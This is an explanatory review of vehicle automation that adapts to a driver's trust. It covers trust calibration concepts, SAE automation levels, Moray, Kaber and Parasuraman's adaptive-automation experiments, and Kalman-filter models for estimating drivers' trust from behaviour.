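# Vehicle automation that adapts to the driver's trust, and the evidence on calibration and safety

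## What it means for a car to adapt to the driver's trust

Some proposed driving systems estimate how much the driver trusts them and respond by taking on more or less of the driving, showing more of what they detect, or warning earlier. They are a kind of adaptive automation, which changes its share of a task, or its behaviour towards the operator, during the task. The idea grew out of human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, particularly laboratory experiments by Neville Moray, David Kaber and their colleagues on tasks other than driving.

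Suppose a car can keep its lane and hold its distance from the vehicle ahead. It works well on open motorway but often fails at roadworks, where cones and temporary markings contradict the painted lines. One driver starts a film ten minutes into the trip and is still watching it when the car reaches the first cones. Another keeps switching the automation off on straight, empty road, and drives by hand for an hour when the automation would have worked well.

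The usual terms for describing these two drivers come from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, and the agent can be a machine. Reliance is the driver's behavior, either leaving control to the automation or taking it back. Trust calibration is the match between the driver's trust and what the automation can do in the present conditions. A driver who believes the car will manage the cones overtrusts it, and one who doubts it on the empty straight undertrusts it (Lee and See call this distrust). The corresponding errors in reliance are misuse and disuse. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used misuse to mean overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have done the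 job.

Behaviour alone does not prove either diagnosis. Lee and See place trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions. Factors such as workload, the driver's confidence in their own skill and the effort of engaging the system can affect whether trust leads to action. The film-watcher may think poorly of the automation but be too bored to care, and the other driver may trust the car but like driving. Researchers who measure both attitudes and actions have found that they can differ. In the driving study *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants' trust ratings came to follow the car's actual performance regardless of their initial trust, but that initial trust was still reflected in their behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes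 a similar difference outside driving, between people's trust ratings and how often they followed an AI's advice.

### Who has to watch the road

Whether watching a film counts as misuse depends on what the car's designers expect of the person in the driver's seat. The engineering body SAE International sets out the standard scale in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full automation on any road), and the most important boundary here is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE's chart, reproduced in PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes both levels. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human is still driving and must supervise constantly, stepping in whenever safety requires it. At Level 3 the human is not driving while the feature is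 on, but must drive when the feature requests it. The role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* calls this person the "fallback-ready user".

So at Level 2, watching the film is misuse from the first minute, with or without cones. SAE states that a driver who fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. At Level 3, watching the same film may be harmless, depending on whether the viewer can take over when requested. As an example of good calibration, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe a driver who gets ready to resume control when expecting a takeover request.

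The SAE level describes whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so a car can change levels during a trip, and an adaptive system can trigger the change. The scale does not cover warnings or emergency braking, so a car that adapts to the driver by changing only its warnings stays at the same SAE level.

### Triggers and levers

An adaptive system has a trigger, the measured quantity that makes it change, and a lever, the thing it changes. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classified both in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*. Triggers can come from the operator, the machine, the environment, the task, and time or place. Levers include who does a task, when it is done, how the person and machine exchange information, and what that information contains. Earlier classifications dealt mostly with who does the task. The wider list suits cars better because a car can also adapt by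 showing a new message or driving more gently, which doesn't change who does the task.

| Trigger | Lever | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated trust | Messages | The car shows a wary driver what it detects, and warns an overconfident one |
| Estimated trust | Driving style | The car brakes earlier and leaves longer gaps for a wary driver |
| Estimated trust | Level of automation | The car offers a wary driver the steering back |
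| Estimated trust | Route | The car picks a road with fewer difficult junctions |
| Driver's gaze | Messages | An alarm sounds when the driver looks away from the road for too long |
| Driver's workload | Level of automation | The car takes over speed control when the driver shows signs of overload |
| Road conditions | Level of automation | The car requests a takeover ahead of roadworks |

Only the rows that begin with estimated trust describe adaptation to trust. A car that sounds an alarm whenever the driver's eyes leave the road for a fixed time is adapting to attention. The same cabin camera could be used to adapt to trust if gaze were one input to an estimate of trust, and that estimate triggered the alarm. Estimating trust adds a step that can go wrong, so it is justified only if it does something the plain alarm cannot, such as recognising a driver who watches the road closely because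 they do not believe the car will stay on it.

Johnson (2025) distinguishes adaptive systems, which shift control by themselves when a trigger occurs, from adaptable ones, in which the human starts the change. A driver who keeps pressing the off switch is using adaptable automation, which even ordinary cruise control offers.

Adaptation has drawbacks whatever triggers it. Operators build mental models of a machine, and Feigh and colleagues warn that changes in the style of interaction can disrupt them. Drivers calibrate their trust by learning what the car does, which is harder when the car keeps changing its behavior. Feigh and colleagues also observe that researchers have paid more attention to when an adaptation should begin than to how long it should last and when it should end, although unexpected autopilot disengagements have caused aviation accidents.

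### Fitting the car to the trust, or the trust to the car

"Adapting to trust" covers two aims that can conflict. A designer can take the driver's trust as given and fit the car to it, or can try to change that trust to match what the car can do. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications and found that most interventions adjust the user to the system, while in adaptive ones the system also adjusts to the user. Their two examples of adaptive calibration are quite different. One is a system that displays a cue when a person relies on it too much or too little. The other is a robot that infers its human partner's trust and considers it when choosing what to do next.

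For the driver who keeps switching the automation off, fitting the car to the driver's trust might mean lower speeds and longer gaps. The ride would become more comfortable, but the undertrust might not change. To raise the trust, the car would drive as before and show the driver, for example, that it has detected the lorry merging from the right. The difference is more serious for the driver watching a film. A car that matched this driver's trust would carry on without prompting the driver, who is content, while a car designed to calibrate trust would interrupt the film. A middle course is to leave the trust alone and compensate for it, for example by slowing well before the cones because this driver will be late to react. Cutting the level of automation for a driver who overtrusts it, though an obvious response, needs the most care because it gives control to the person least ready to take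 it.

In principle, the machine can also reduce the mismatch by becoming more trustworthy. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot testbed that estimates the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, subtracts the second from the first, and responds when the difference passes a threshold. Corrections to the chatbot's output narrowed the gap on all six occasions when users were overtrusting, whereas supplementary explanations did so on only one of four. These numbers are very small, and the scoring rule probably explains much of the difference, because it counted a correction as evidence of trustworthiness but not a supplementary explanation. Still, the distinction between changing what a system does and explaining it also applies to cars. A car cannot become good at roadworks halfway through a trip, but it can make them easier to handle by slowing down.

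### The calibration gap

If the driver watching a film rates their trust in the automation at 90 out of 100, and the automation handles 70% of the events it meets, the 20-point difference does not necessarily measure how much the driver overtrusts it.

The 70% is an average and can hide large differences between situations. If the car faces 75 events on open road and 25 at roadworks, and handles 68 and 2 of them respectively, its overall success rate is 70%. Trust of 90 is almost exactly right on open road, where the success rate is about 91%, but 82 points too high at roadworks, where the rate is 8%. A second driver whose trust stays at 70 all day has an overall gap of zero, yet undertrusts the car by about 21 points on open road and overtrusts it by 62 at roadworks. This driver's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust separates different levels of capability,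 and temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment.

Drivers struggle to acquire either from uneventful driving. Walker and colleagues argue that experience should be measured by the number of different situations a driver has met, not by hours or kilometres. They describe an on-road study in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. Limitations that the drivers had read about in the manual but never met on the road faded from their understanding of the system. A month of open motorway could have the same effect on the film-watcher's understanding.

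A deeper problem is that the subtraction puts an attitude and a success rate on one scale. Suppose a driver answers 5 on a trust questionnaire that runs from 1 to 7. Dividing by 7 gives a trust score of 71 out of 100, but rescaling so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 100 gives 67. If the car handles 70% of events, the same answer counts as slight overtrust under the first conversion and slight undertrust under the second. How much trust is warranted also depends on how serious the failures are. A 70% success rate may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy lane changes, but even 99% is too low if they are collisions with road workers.

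Ding and colleagues had this problem with a working system. They set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, its underlying model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. They derived users' initial trust from a questionnaire, which gave a mean of 0.658. All 15 sessions therefore started in "under-trust", although the users had reported a fairly positive attitude to the chatbot. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that no one has independently established that the two numbers are comparable.

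Most researchers avoid the subtraction, which limits what they can conclude. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common method is to compare a group using a reliable system with a group using an unreliable one and check that the first group trusts more. This can show that people tell the systems apart, but not whether they overtrust or undertrust them, because both groups may trust too much. A stricter method defines the ideal behaviour in advance and counts departures from it. In one image-screening task they describe, handing 18 images to an automated aid counted as overtrust and handing over 10 as undertrust. But this method measures reliance, which can differ from trust because a participant may hand over images just to save effort. Other researchers decide by convention what counts as overtrust. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) treat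 the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust, without measuring what the technology can do. That is a reasonable prompt to look closer, but a car needs a better measure to decide whether to interrupt a film.

### From an estimate of trust to a safer drive

The claim that a trust-adaptive car is safer depends on three conditions. The car must estimate the driver's trust from signals available during the drive. Acting on the estimate must bring that trust more in line with the car's capability. Better calibration must then make driving safer, with fewer crashes or at least better takeovers.

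Researchers often describe the whole chain when they have tested only part of it. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) reports good predictions of trust from bodily signals, then describes a future system that would use them to detect overtrust and undertrust as they arise, with safety as one of the goals. The paper's results cover only the predictions. The proposed system is sensible, but a designer with accurate estimates of trust would still need to find out which messages shift a driver's trust, and by how much.

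The second link is difficult to measure. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers distinguish trust calibration from appropriate reliance but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by how often people follow an AI's predictions. An adaptive car that got drivers to switch off the automation at roadworks could therefore appear to have calibrated their trust even if their attitude had not changed. The difference may not affect safety on that trip, but it matters if the driver's next trip is in a car without the adaptation.

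The third link seems plausible, and Walker and colleagues argue that the safe deployment of automated vehicles depends on drivers developing appropriate trust. But a driver who knows precisely what the car cannot do may still be drowsy, or need several seconds to make sense of the traffic cones ahead. The third link also risks being circular. Walker and colleagues remark that slow or inadequate responses to automation failures can often be interpreted as overtrust. If researchers infer overtrust from late takeovers, the two will occur together in every data set by definition. To test the link, researchers have to measure trust separately, before the car requests a takeover.

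## Laboratory experiments outside driving: Moray, Kaber and their colleagues

Neville Moray and his doctoral student John Lee asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill bacteria. The operator could leave each of the plant's three controllers on automatic or do its job by hand. Lee and Moray had the operators rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control, and recorded which mode they used. This gave separate measurements of trust and reliance.

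*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant. In the first, some faults were brief and others continuous. Both kinds affected trust over several trials, not just in the trial where the fault occurred. Lee and Moray described this pattern with a "trust transfer function", an equation for how trust changes over time. In an adaptive car, the driver's trust straight after a failure may therefore be a poor guide to their trust ten minutes later.

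### Trust minus self-confidence

In Lee's second experiment, operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when they trusted themselves more. Lee fitted a time-series model that predicted automation use partly from its earlier values and partly from trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias. The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in automation use.

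A simplified model with invented coefficients shows how this works. Let U be the percentage of the time that an operator leaves a controller on automatic, and let T and S be trust and self-confidence, each from 0 to 10:

U (this trial) = 0.6 × U (last trial) + 4 × (T − S) + 16

The first term represents habit, the second represents the effect of trust relative to self-confidence, and the 16 represents this operator's general liking for automation. With trust at 8 and self-confidence at 6, use settles at 60%. If a fault cuts trust to 4 and it stays there, use falls gradually toward 20% over several trials, reaching 44% on the next trial, then 34%, then 29%.

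Trust explains only part of the 60.9% to 86.5% of behaviour that the model accounts for. Some of the fit comes from individual bias, and in a model of this kind some usually comes from past behaviour. However, the model held up in Lee's third experiment, which used different faults, and the biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

Researchers still subtract self-confidence from trust. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of face matching, participants rated their trust in the algorithm and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 10, and the difference served as "relative trust". This is easier to defend than subtracting a success rate from a trust rating, since the same person gives both answers on the same scale. But the difference doesn't measure calibration, because it predicts whether the person or the algorithm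 will do the task, not which of them should.

It also makes trust harder to infer from behaviour. Suppose one driver has trust of 8 and self-confidence of 9, and another has trust of 4 and self-confidence of 2. The second driver trusts the car half as much but is more likely to leave it in control. Similarly, *Understanding Is Key* reports that participants in the pasteurisation plant turned to unreliable automation when conditions became too difficult for them to manage by hand. A car that treated every press of the off switch as distrust would underestimate the first driver's trust, because that driver trusts the automation but is more confident in their own driving.

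Where operators look may be more informative. Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted, and that they monitored automation less the more they trusted it. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators also checked controllers more often when they did not trust them. These results are an early basis for estimating a driver's trust from their gaze.

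Later work has given less support to other findings from the plant. Muir and Moray concluded that trust is based first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, was the best predictor of overall trust.

Trust does not always follow changes in reliability. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, reliability rose over the session for one group and fell for the other, but trust ratings did not differ detectably between the groups or from one block of trials to the next. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes a similar experiment in which participants received immediate feedback. The automation's initial reliability affected their trust, but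 only their performance followed the later changes. A gradual change may be harder to notice than a distinct fault. A driver's trust therefore may not fall as a car's sensors slowly get worse in heavy rain.

### When there is no time to ask

The pasteurisation plant was adaptable rather than adaptive, because the operators did all the switching. Moray later worked with Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh to study machines that change the allocation of control themselves. In their approach, which they called situation-adaptive autonomy, the level of automation varies with the situation, and the machine may decide without the operator's consent when time is critical.

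This research uses Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which differs from SAE's. Sheridan's levels describe who makes a decision and who is told about it. At level 4 the computer suggests an action, at level 5 it carries the action out if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human. A lecture by Inagaki (2016) includes a level 6.5, which comes from work with Itoh and Moray. At this level the computer tells the operator what it is about to do, then does it without leaving time for a veto.

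Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the aviation problem that led to the case for letting a machine act without consent. If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating for takeoff, the pilot should abort if the speed is below a critical value called V1 and continue if it is above. The pilot has only a second or two to recognise the alert, judge the situation and act, but may hesitate, and the alert may be false.

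Whether the computer or the pilot should decide depends on speed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5% of alerts are false and that an unnecessary abort carries a loss of 1 unit. A computer that always aborts on an alert then has an expected loss of 0.05. Suppose also that a pilot never falls for a false alert but hesitates too long once in a hundred times. Close to V1, a late abort could run the aircraft off the runway, a loss of 20 units, so the pilot's expected loss is 0.2 and the computer should decide. Far below V1, hesitating might mean a loss of 1 unit, so the pilot's expected loss is 0.01 and the pilot should decide. Inagaki's fuller model leads to the same pattern, with a range of speeds in between where the better choice depends on circumstances. In an experiment with Moray and another colleague, Inagaki also found that a better display alone did not make decisions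 as accurate as trading authority between human and computer did.

Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, analysed people's ratings of trust in automation that could take over decisions when time was critical. People trusted the automation more when it was more reliable. The researchers fitted a first-order lag model, in which trust moves part of the way towards a new level at each step, and found that trust fell when the automation made an error and also when it was right but the person disagreed with it.

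Itoh and colleagues looked separately at cases where the automation took safety action and participants could not intervene. Trust did not decline when the automation was 100% reliable, but participants tended to lower their ratings when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. The second result is more relevant to driving because no car is perfectly reliable. The researchers concluded that acceptance depends heavily on the operator's situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. For example, a driver who has not seen a cyclist may regard a correct emergency stop as a malfunction.

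In 2000 the same three researchers published another study, on managing faults in time-critical tasks. Inagaki cites it as an application of adaptive automation to process control. Inagaki later studied the question of authority in driving experiments.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Time pressure is one reason to shift control to a machine, but David Kaber and Mica Endsley were more concerned with how handing over control affects people. An operator who only watches tends to become less skilled at manual control, less vigilant and less aware of the situation, yet has to step in when something goes wrong. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge (1983) had pointed out the irony that the human contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

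Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divided a control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. Thirty people worked at various levels of automation, each of which split these functions differently between human and computer, and the automation sometimes failed. While it worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves were worse at recovering. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was worse when human and computer generated options jointly than when either did it alone.

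The result is a concern for cars because lane keeping and cruise control mostly automate the carrying out of actions (steering, accelerating and braking). In this experiment, that kind of automation helped most in normal conditions and hurt most after a failure.

One remedy is to give the operator regular spells of manual control. Kaber and Endsley (2004) tested this in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* by alternating manual and automated periods. Automation was on for 20%, 40% or 60% of the task time, at a low, intermediate or high level, and they compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control. A secondary monitoring task measured how much attention participants had to spare. Kaber's thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, which has a closely matching design, reports 30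 participants and describes the secondary task as watching a gauge.

The level of automation largely determined performance on the main task and situation awareness. Low-level automation gave the best performance, while intermediate levels gave better situation awareness without improving performance or reducing workload. The proportion of time under automation had little effect on main-task performance or situation awareness, but it was the main influence on perceived workload and on the secondary task, which was monitoring a gauge. People monitored the gauge better when the automation was in control for more of the time.

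The level of automation that produced the best performance did not do so when combined with the amount of automated time that was best overall. Kaber and Endsley nevertheless read the results as generally supporting both intermediate levels of automation and adaptive automation. The evidence for adaptive automation is narrower than that reading suggests. Alternation gave people some relief, but performance and awareness depended on which functions the machine took on, and a designer can choose those in advance without adaptation.

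The changes in this experiment also followed a schedule, regardless of the operator's state. Inagaki calls allocation dynamic if it changes over time, and adaptive if it changes according to some criterion, such as the operator's workload. By these definitions, Kaber and Endsley tested dynamic rather than adaptive allocation. A driver who had to steer for five minutes in every fifteen would get practice at manual control, but those five minutes might come in the middle of roadworks.

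### Automation that responds to the operator's performance

Kaber and later colleagues ran a closed-loop test, in which the system switched automation on and off during the session according to an estimate of the person's workload instead of a timetable. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005) gave eight people a simulated air traffic control task and a gauge to watch. When they neglected the gauge, the system treated this as a sign of high workload and automated part of the air traffic task. When their gauge-watching improved, it returned them to manual control.

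Perry and colleagues measured situation awareness by freezing the simulation, blanking the display and asking questions about the aircraft. Participants perceived the traffic best when the automation helped them gather information by showing each aircraft's route and speed as a scan line passed over it. They tended to understand the situation better in manual periods than in automated ones, though the difference was marginally significant.

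People also landed fewer planes in the manual periods after the system withdrew an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts between aircraft than after it withdrew one that only supplied information. Perry and colleagues suggest that people needed time to go back to spotting conflicts themselves. A driver taking over from a car that has been making all the decisions faces the same kind of adjustment.

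The designer has to decide when the automation should change, and whether the computer should suggest each change or impose it. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, tested both approaches with 40 people, using the gauge as the trigger. During automated periods, people performed better when the computer had suggested the change. Clamann had expected suggestions to be a burden when the automation helped with harder thinking, but found no sign of this. Other experiments support letting the machine decide. Inagaki cites one suggesting that people gain less from automation they must switch on themselves when workload changes abruptly, and another in which tired people were less likely to switch it on even when they were supposed to.

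Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, compared adaptive automation with manual control and also with the same automation switched on for everyone, because an advantage over manual control shows only that automation helps. Sixteen young adults ran simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets seen from an uncrewed aircraft, directed a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio calls, and pressed the space bar when they noticed that an icon on the map had moved.

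In the static condition, an aid that identified targets came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on at that point only if the participant had detected fewer than half of the four icon moves so far. The table gives results for the second half of the mission, except for workload, which participants rated for the whole mission.

| Measure | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
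|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The difference between the two kinds of aid was statistically significant for icon moves and workload, but not for the situation questions. The relative gain in icon moves is about 35%, although the paper's results section gives 54%.

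This gain is hard to credit to adaptation, because the adaptive aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions (four per participant), at the same moment as in the static condition. Parasuraman and colleagues got the same statistical results when they left out the participants whose aid had stayed off. For the remaining participants, the aid worked identically in both conditions, so tailoring it to the individual cannot explain why they did better in the adaptive one. The gain might be due to chance, given the sample of 16, or to some other difference between the conditions.

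The trigger was also very noisy. Someone who notices half of all icon moves will notice at most one out of four about 31% of the time, and would then receive an aid they did not need. A car could collect more observations before acting, but it would then act later.

### Where trust came in

The machines in these experiments adapted to time pressure, a timetable or the operator's performance, not to the operator's trust. Itoh and colleagues measured how adaptation affected trust, and neither Kaber and Endsley nor Parasuraman and colleagues report measuring trust.

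The confusion is understandable. Muir and Moray suggested that trust ratings could help to "predict and optimize the dynamic allocation of functions", which is close to proposing trust as a trigger for adaptation, but their evidence came from operators who allocated the functions themselves. The title of the 2000 paper by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh includes "adaptive automation, trust, and self-confidence", which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that trust drove the adaptation.

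Later descriptions of the field do not give trust this role. A review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines adaptive automation by triggers such as poor task performance and high workload. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) likewise say that in earlier research, automation mostly adapted only after signs of strain or falling performance. They examined whether trust, workload and fatigue could predict how well people would resume manual control when automation failed in simulated air traffic control. A system would need such predictions before it could use trust to decide when to hand back control.

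Inagaki's chapter treats trust mainly as something that adaptation can damage, because a machine that keeps changing is harder to understand. If two conditions look alike to the operator but only one triggers a change, the change will surprise the operator. Using trust as the trigger would make this harder to manage, since each adaptation could alter the trust that the system measures.

### From the control room to the road

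The findings about how people choose between doing a task themselves and leaving it to a machine seem likely to apply to drivers, at least in outline, because drivers also have habits and opinions of their own skill and react to a machine that seems to be wrong. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that false alarms lowered drivers' trust in a warning system and made them slower to brake. The coefficients of Lee's model seem less likely to apply, because they describe people in a simulated plant with frequent faults, whereas a driver may go for months without seeing the automation fail.

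The experiments on switching also suggest a limit on how often a car should adapt. Inagaki describes a study in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Very short cycles disrupted performance. A car could cause the same disruption if it frequently revised its estimate of the driver's trust and changed its level of automation each time. Changing a message would probably be less disruptive, because the driver's task would stay the same.

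The main difference between cars and control rooms is who operates them. Inagaki warns that drivers are not always well trained and may not fully understand the automation in their cars. In one example from the chapter, a car with adaptive cruise control is following a vehicle when another cuts in between them. The driver does not brake, assuming that the system has detected the new car, but the system is still keeping its distance from the old one. The driver's general level of trust might be reasonable. The driver needs a display showing which car the system is following, and an estimate of trust would not reveal that need.

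The performance triggers give more automation to people with too much to do. A driver who overtrusts the car, like the film-watcher, often has too little to do, and the opposite response would be to hand back some of the driving. That could be difficult, since Perry and colleagues' participants had trouble resuming manual work after losing a decision aid, even though they had been at the controls all along.

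## Models that estimate trust from a driver's behaviour

A car that adapts to the driver's trust has to estimate that trust during the drive. It could ask, but frequent questions would interrupt the driver and might change the answers. Engineers have therefore tried to infer trust from the car's recent performance and the driver's behaviour. They expect trust to rise after a correct warning and fall after a missed hazard, and they expect a trusting driver to watch the road less and leave the automation on for longer.

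### Trust as a hidden state

In *Real-Time Estimation of Drivers' Trust in Automated Driving Systems*, Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2021) combined both kinds of evidence for a simulated Level 3 car. The car could keep its lane and speed but could not steer around abandoned vehicles, so it warned the driver to take over when it detected one. The warning system made mistakes, so drivers experienced true alarms, false alarms (a warning with no obstacle) and misses (an obstacle with no warning).

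Their model treats trust, T, as a number from 0 to 100 that changes only at these events. With the values they fitted to their data, the state equation is:

T (after the event) = 0.981 × T (before) + 3.36 L − 0.61 F − 1.30 M + noise

L is 1 for a true alarm and 0 otherwise, and F and M work the same way for false alarms and misses. Without the noise, a trust level of 70 would change to 72.0 after a true alarm, 68.1 after a false alarm and 67.4 after a miss. Most of the drop after a false alarm comes from the multiplier, which reduces trust by about 2% at every event. The false-alarm coefficient is less than two standard errors from zero.

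Individual reactions to false alarms vary a lot. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), trust fell within ten seconds of 25.2% of false alarms and rose after 18.5%. An equation that describes the average reaction can therefore mispredict how a particular driver will react.

The equation is also least plausible at high trust, where overtrusting drivers are likely to be. A driver with a trust score of 95 would pass 100, the top of the scale, after four more true alarms.

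Three observation equations link trust to behaviour between one event and the next:

Share of time looking at a side task = 0.00687 × T + noise

Share of time with the automation on = 0.00910 × T + noise

Side-task points per second = 0.00438 × T + noise

At a trust level of 70, the model predicts that the driver will look at the side task 48% of the time, use the automation 64% of the time and score about 0.31 points per second.

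A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity from imperfect sensor measurements, combines the equations. It predicts trust from the last event, compares the behaviour expected at that level of trust with the observed behaviour, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the level that the observed behaviour suggests. The estimate moves further when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the observation.

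Suppose, using invented numbers, that the filter predicts a trust of 70 with a variance of 100, which means a typical error of 10 points. The driver then watches the road so much that their behaviour suggests a trust of 50, but this measurement is noisier, with a variance of 300. The filter moves the estimate by 100 / (100 + 300), or a quarter, of the 20-point difference. The new estimate is 65, and its variance falls to 75. If nothing else changed and the behaviour suggested 50 again, the smaller variance would mean the estimate moved only a fifth of the remaining difference, to 62. One odd glance therefore has little effect on the estimate, but the filter is also slow to register a real collapse in trust.

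### Eighty drivers, four tests

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues recruited 80 people, who each made two simulated drives with 12 events per drive. One group had only true alarms. The other groups had four errors per drive, which were all false alarms, all misses, or two of each. While the automation was on, participants searched a screen for a letter Q among Os to earn points that could bring them a cash bonus.

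To fit the equations, the researchers needed a "true" trust value at every event. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each drive, and after each event they rated the change in their trust on a five-level scale from "Decreased Significantly" to "Increased Significantly". The researchers worked backwards from the final questionnaire, counting each step on the scale as 3 points. No event could therefore change trust by more than 6 points, so the data could not show a sudden loss of trust larger than that. The researchers got similar results when they counted each step as 1 to 3 points, but the size of the fitted effects depends on that choice.

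The researchers fitted the model to 76 participants and tested it on the other four, one from each group. They report errors below 10% of the scale for one driver and below 20% for the other three. The average errors for some drives were slightly worse than this, reaching 10.0 points for the first driver and 20.7 for one of the other drivers, while the lowest was 2.7. Four people are too few to show how often a car's estimate would be wrong by 20 points, which could make a driver with a trust of 70 look like one with a trust of 90.

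Much of the error came from the starting level. When the first estimate was far from the driver's own rating, the two usually converged over the following events, but for one driver they had not converged after 12 events. The first estimates were probably off because the filter makes them from behaviour alone, and people differ greatly in how much they look at a side task. In the middle half of the measurements, drivers looked at it 32% to 65% of the time. Calculating from the published numbers, two drivers at the ends of that range, with average scores on the other measures, would start with estimates of about 69 and 84 even if they trusted the car equally.

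Azevedo-Sa and colleagues fitted the model with a personal offset for each participant to absorb differences between people, but the offset for a new driver is unknown. The filter also underestimates its error. With the published parameters, its estimate of the typical error settles at less than 2 points, far below most of the errors in the test. A control system that relied on that figure would treat the trust estimates as more accurate than they are. The researchers recognise that the parameters could vary drastically between drivers and suggest that the car should learn them for each person.

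The model's event terms require the car to identify its own false alarms and missed obstacles, which a real car cannot always do. A car that fails to detect traffic cones cannot record a miss at that moment, although the driver may already trust it less. The researchers suggest that the car could correct the record using sensor data as it gets closer, or that drivers could report missed obstacles, as they do in navigation apps.

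Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving*, also estimated trust with a Kalman filter, using measures of driving behaviour around traffic events. They too found that the estimates moved closer to drivers' own ratings over time. Because the estimates take time to improve, the method may suit a daily commuter better than someone in a hire car.

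### Adding perceived risk and workload

A driver may take over because the road looks dangerous, even if their general trust in the car has not changed. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, therefore modelled trust, perceived risk and workload together. Each has its own equation, which the model updates every second. For trust it is:

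T (next second) = a × T (now) + b × D + c

D is 1 at roadworks and 0 elsewhere. The parameter a describes how strongly trust persists, b describes the effect of roadworks, and c describes a steady drift. The model predicts that the automation will be on if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. The researchers fitted all 12 parameters, including the three thresholds, separately for each driver.

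The thresholds help because, on any trust scale, one person's 60 may be another's 80. If a driver tends to switch the automation on at 70, a rating of 60 means that this driver is close to using it. Like the difference between trust and self-confidence, the threshold predicts reliance but does not measure calibration.

Sixteen people drove a simulated Level 3 car through a town with several construction zones, turning the automation on and off as they liked. At some of the stops, the researchers paused the simulation and asked for ratings of trust, workload and the risk of an accident. For nine drivers, the model's typical error was within 10 points out of 100 on all three ratings. For 13 drivers, it was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on. The results for three of those 13 are less impressive, because their fitted models never crossed a threshold and so predicted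 that the driver would never switch.

For the seven drivers whom the model had described well on both counts, the researchers then fitted it to the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second half. The predicted ratings stayed within the 10-point limit on all three measures for only one driver. Accuracy in predicting reliance was above 80% for four of the seven, but 67%, 41% and 36% for the others. One driver's workload ratings had not changed in the first half, so the model could not learn what would change them. In the best case, seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of driving were enough to predict all three of a driver's takeovers in the second half.

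### Ranges instead of best guesses

A Kalman filter assumes that errors follow a bell curve whose spread is known, and a few minutes of one person's driving may not be enough to estimate that spread. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) assumed only that errors have a maximum size. Their estimator tracks the set of all trust, risk and workload values still consistent with the evidence.

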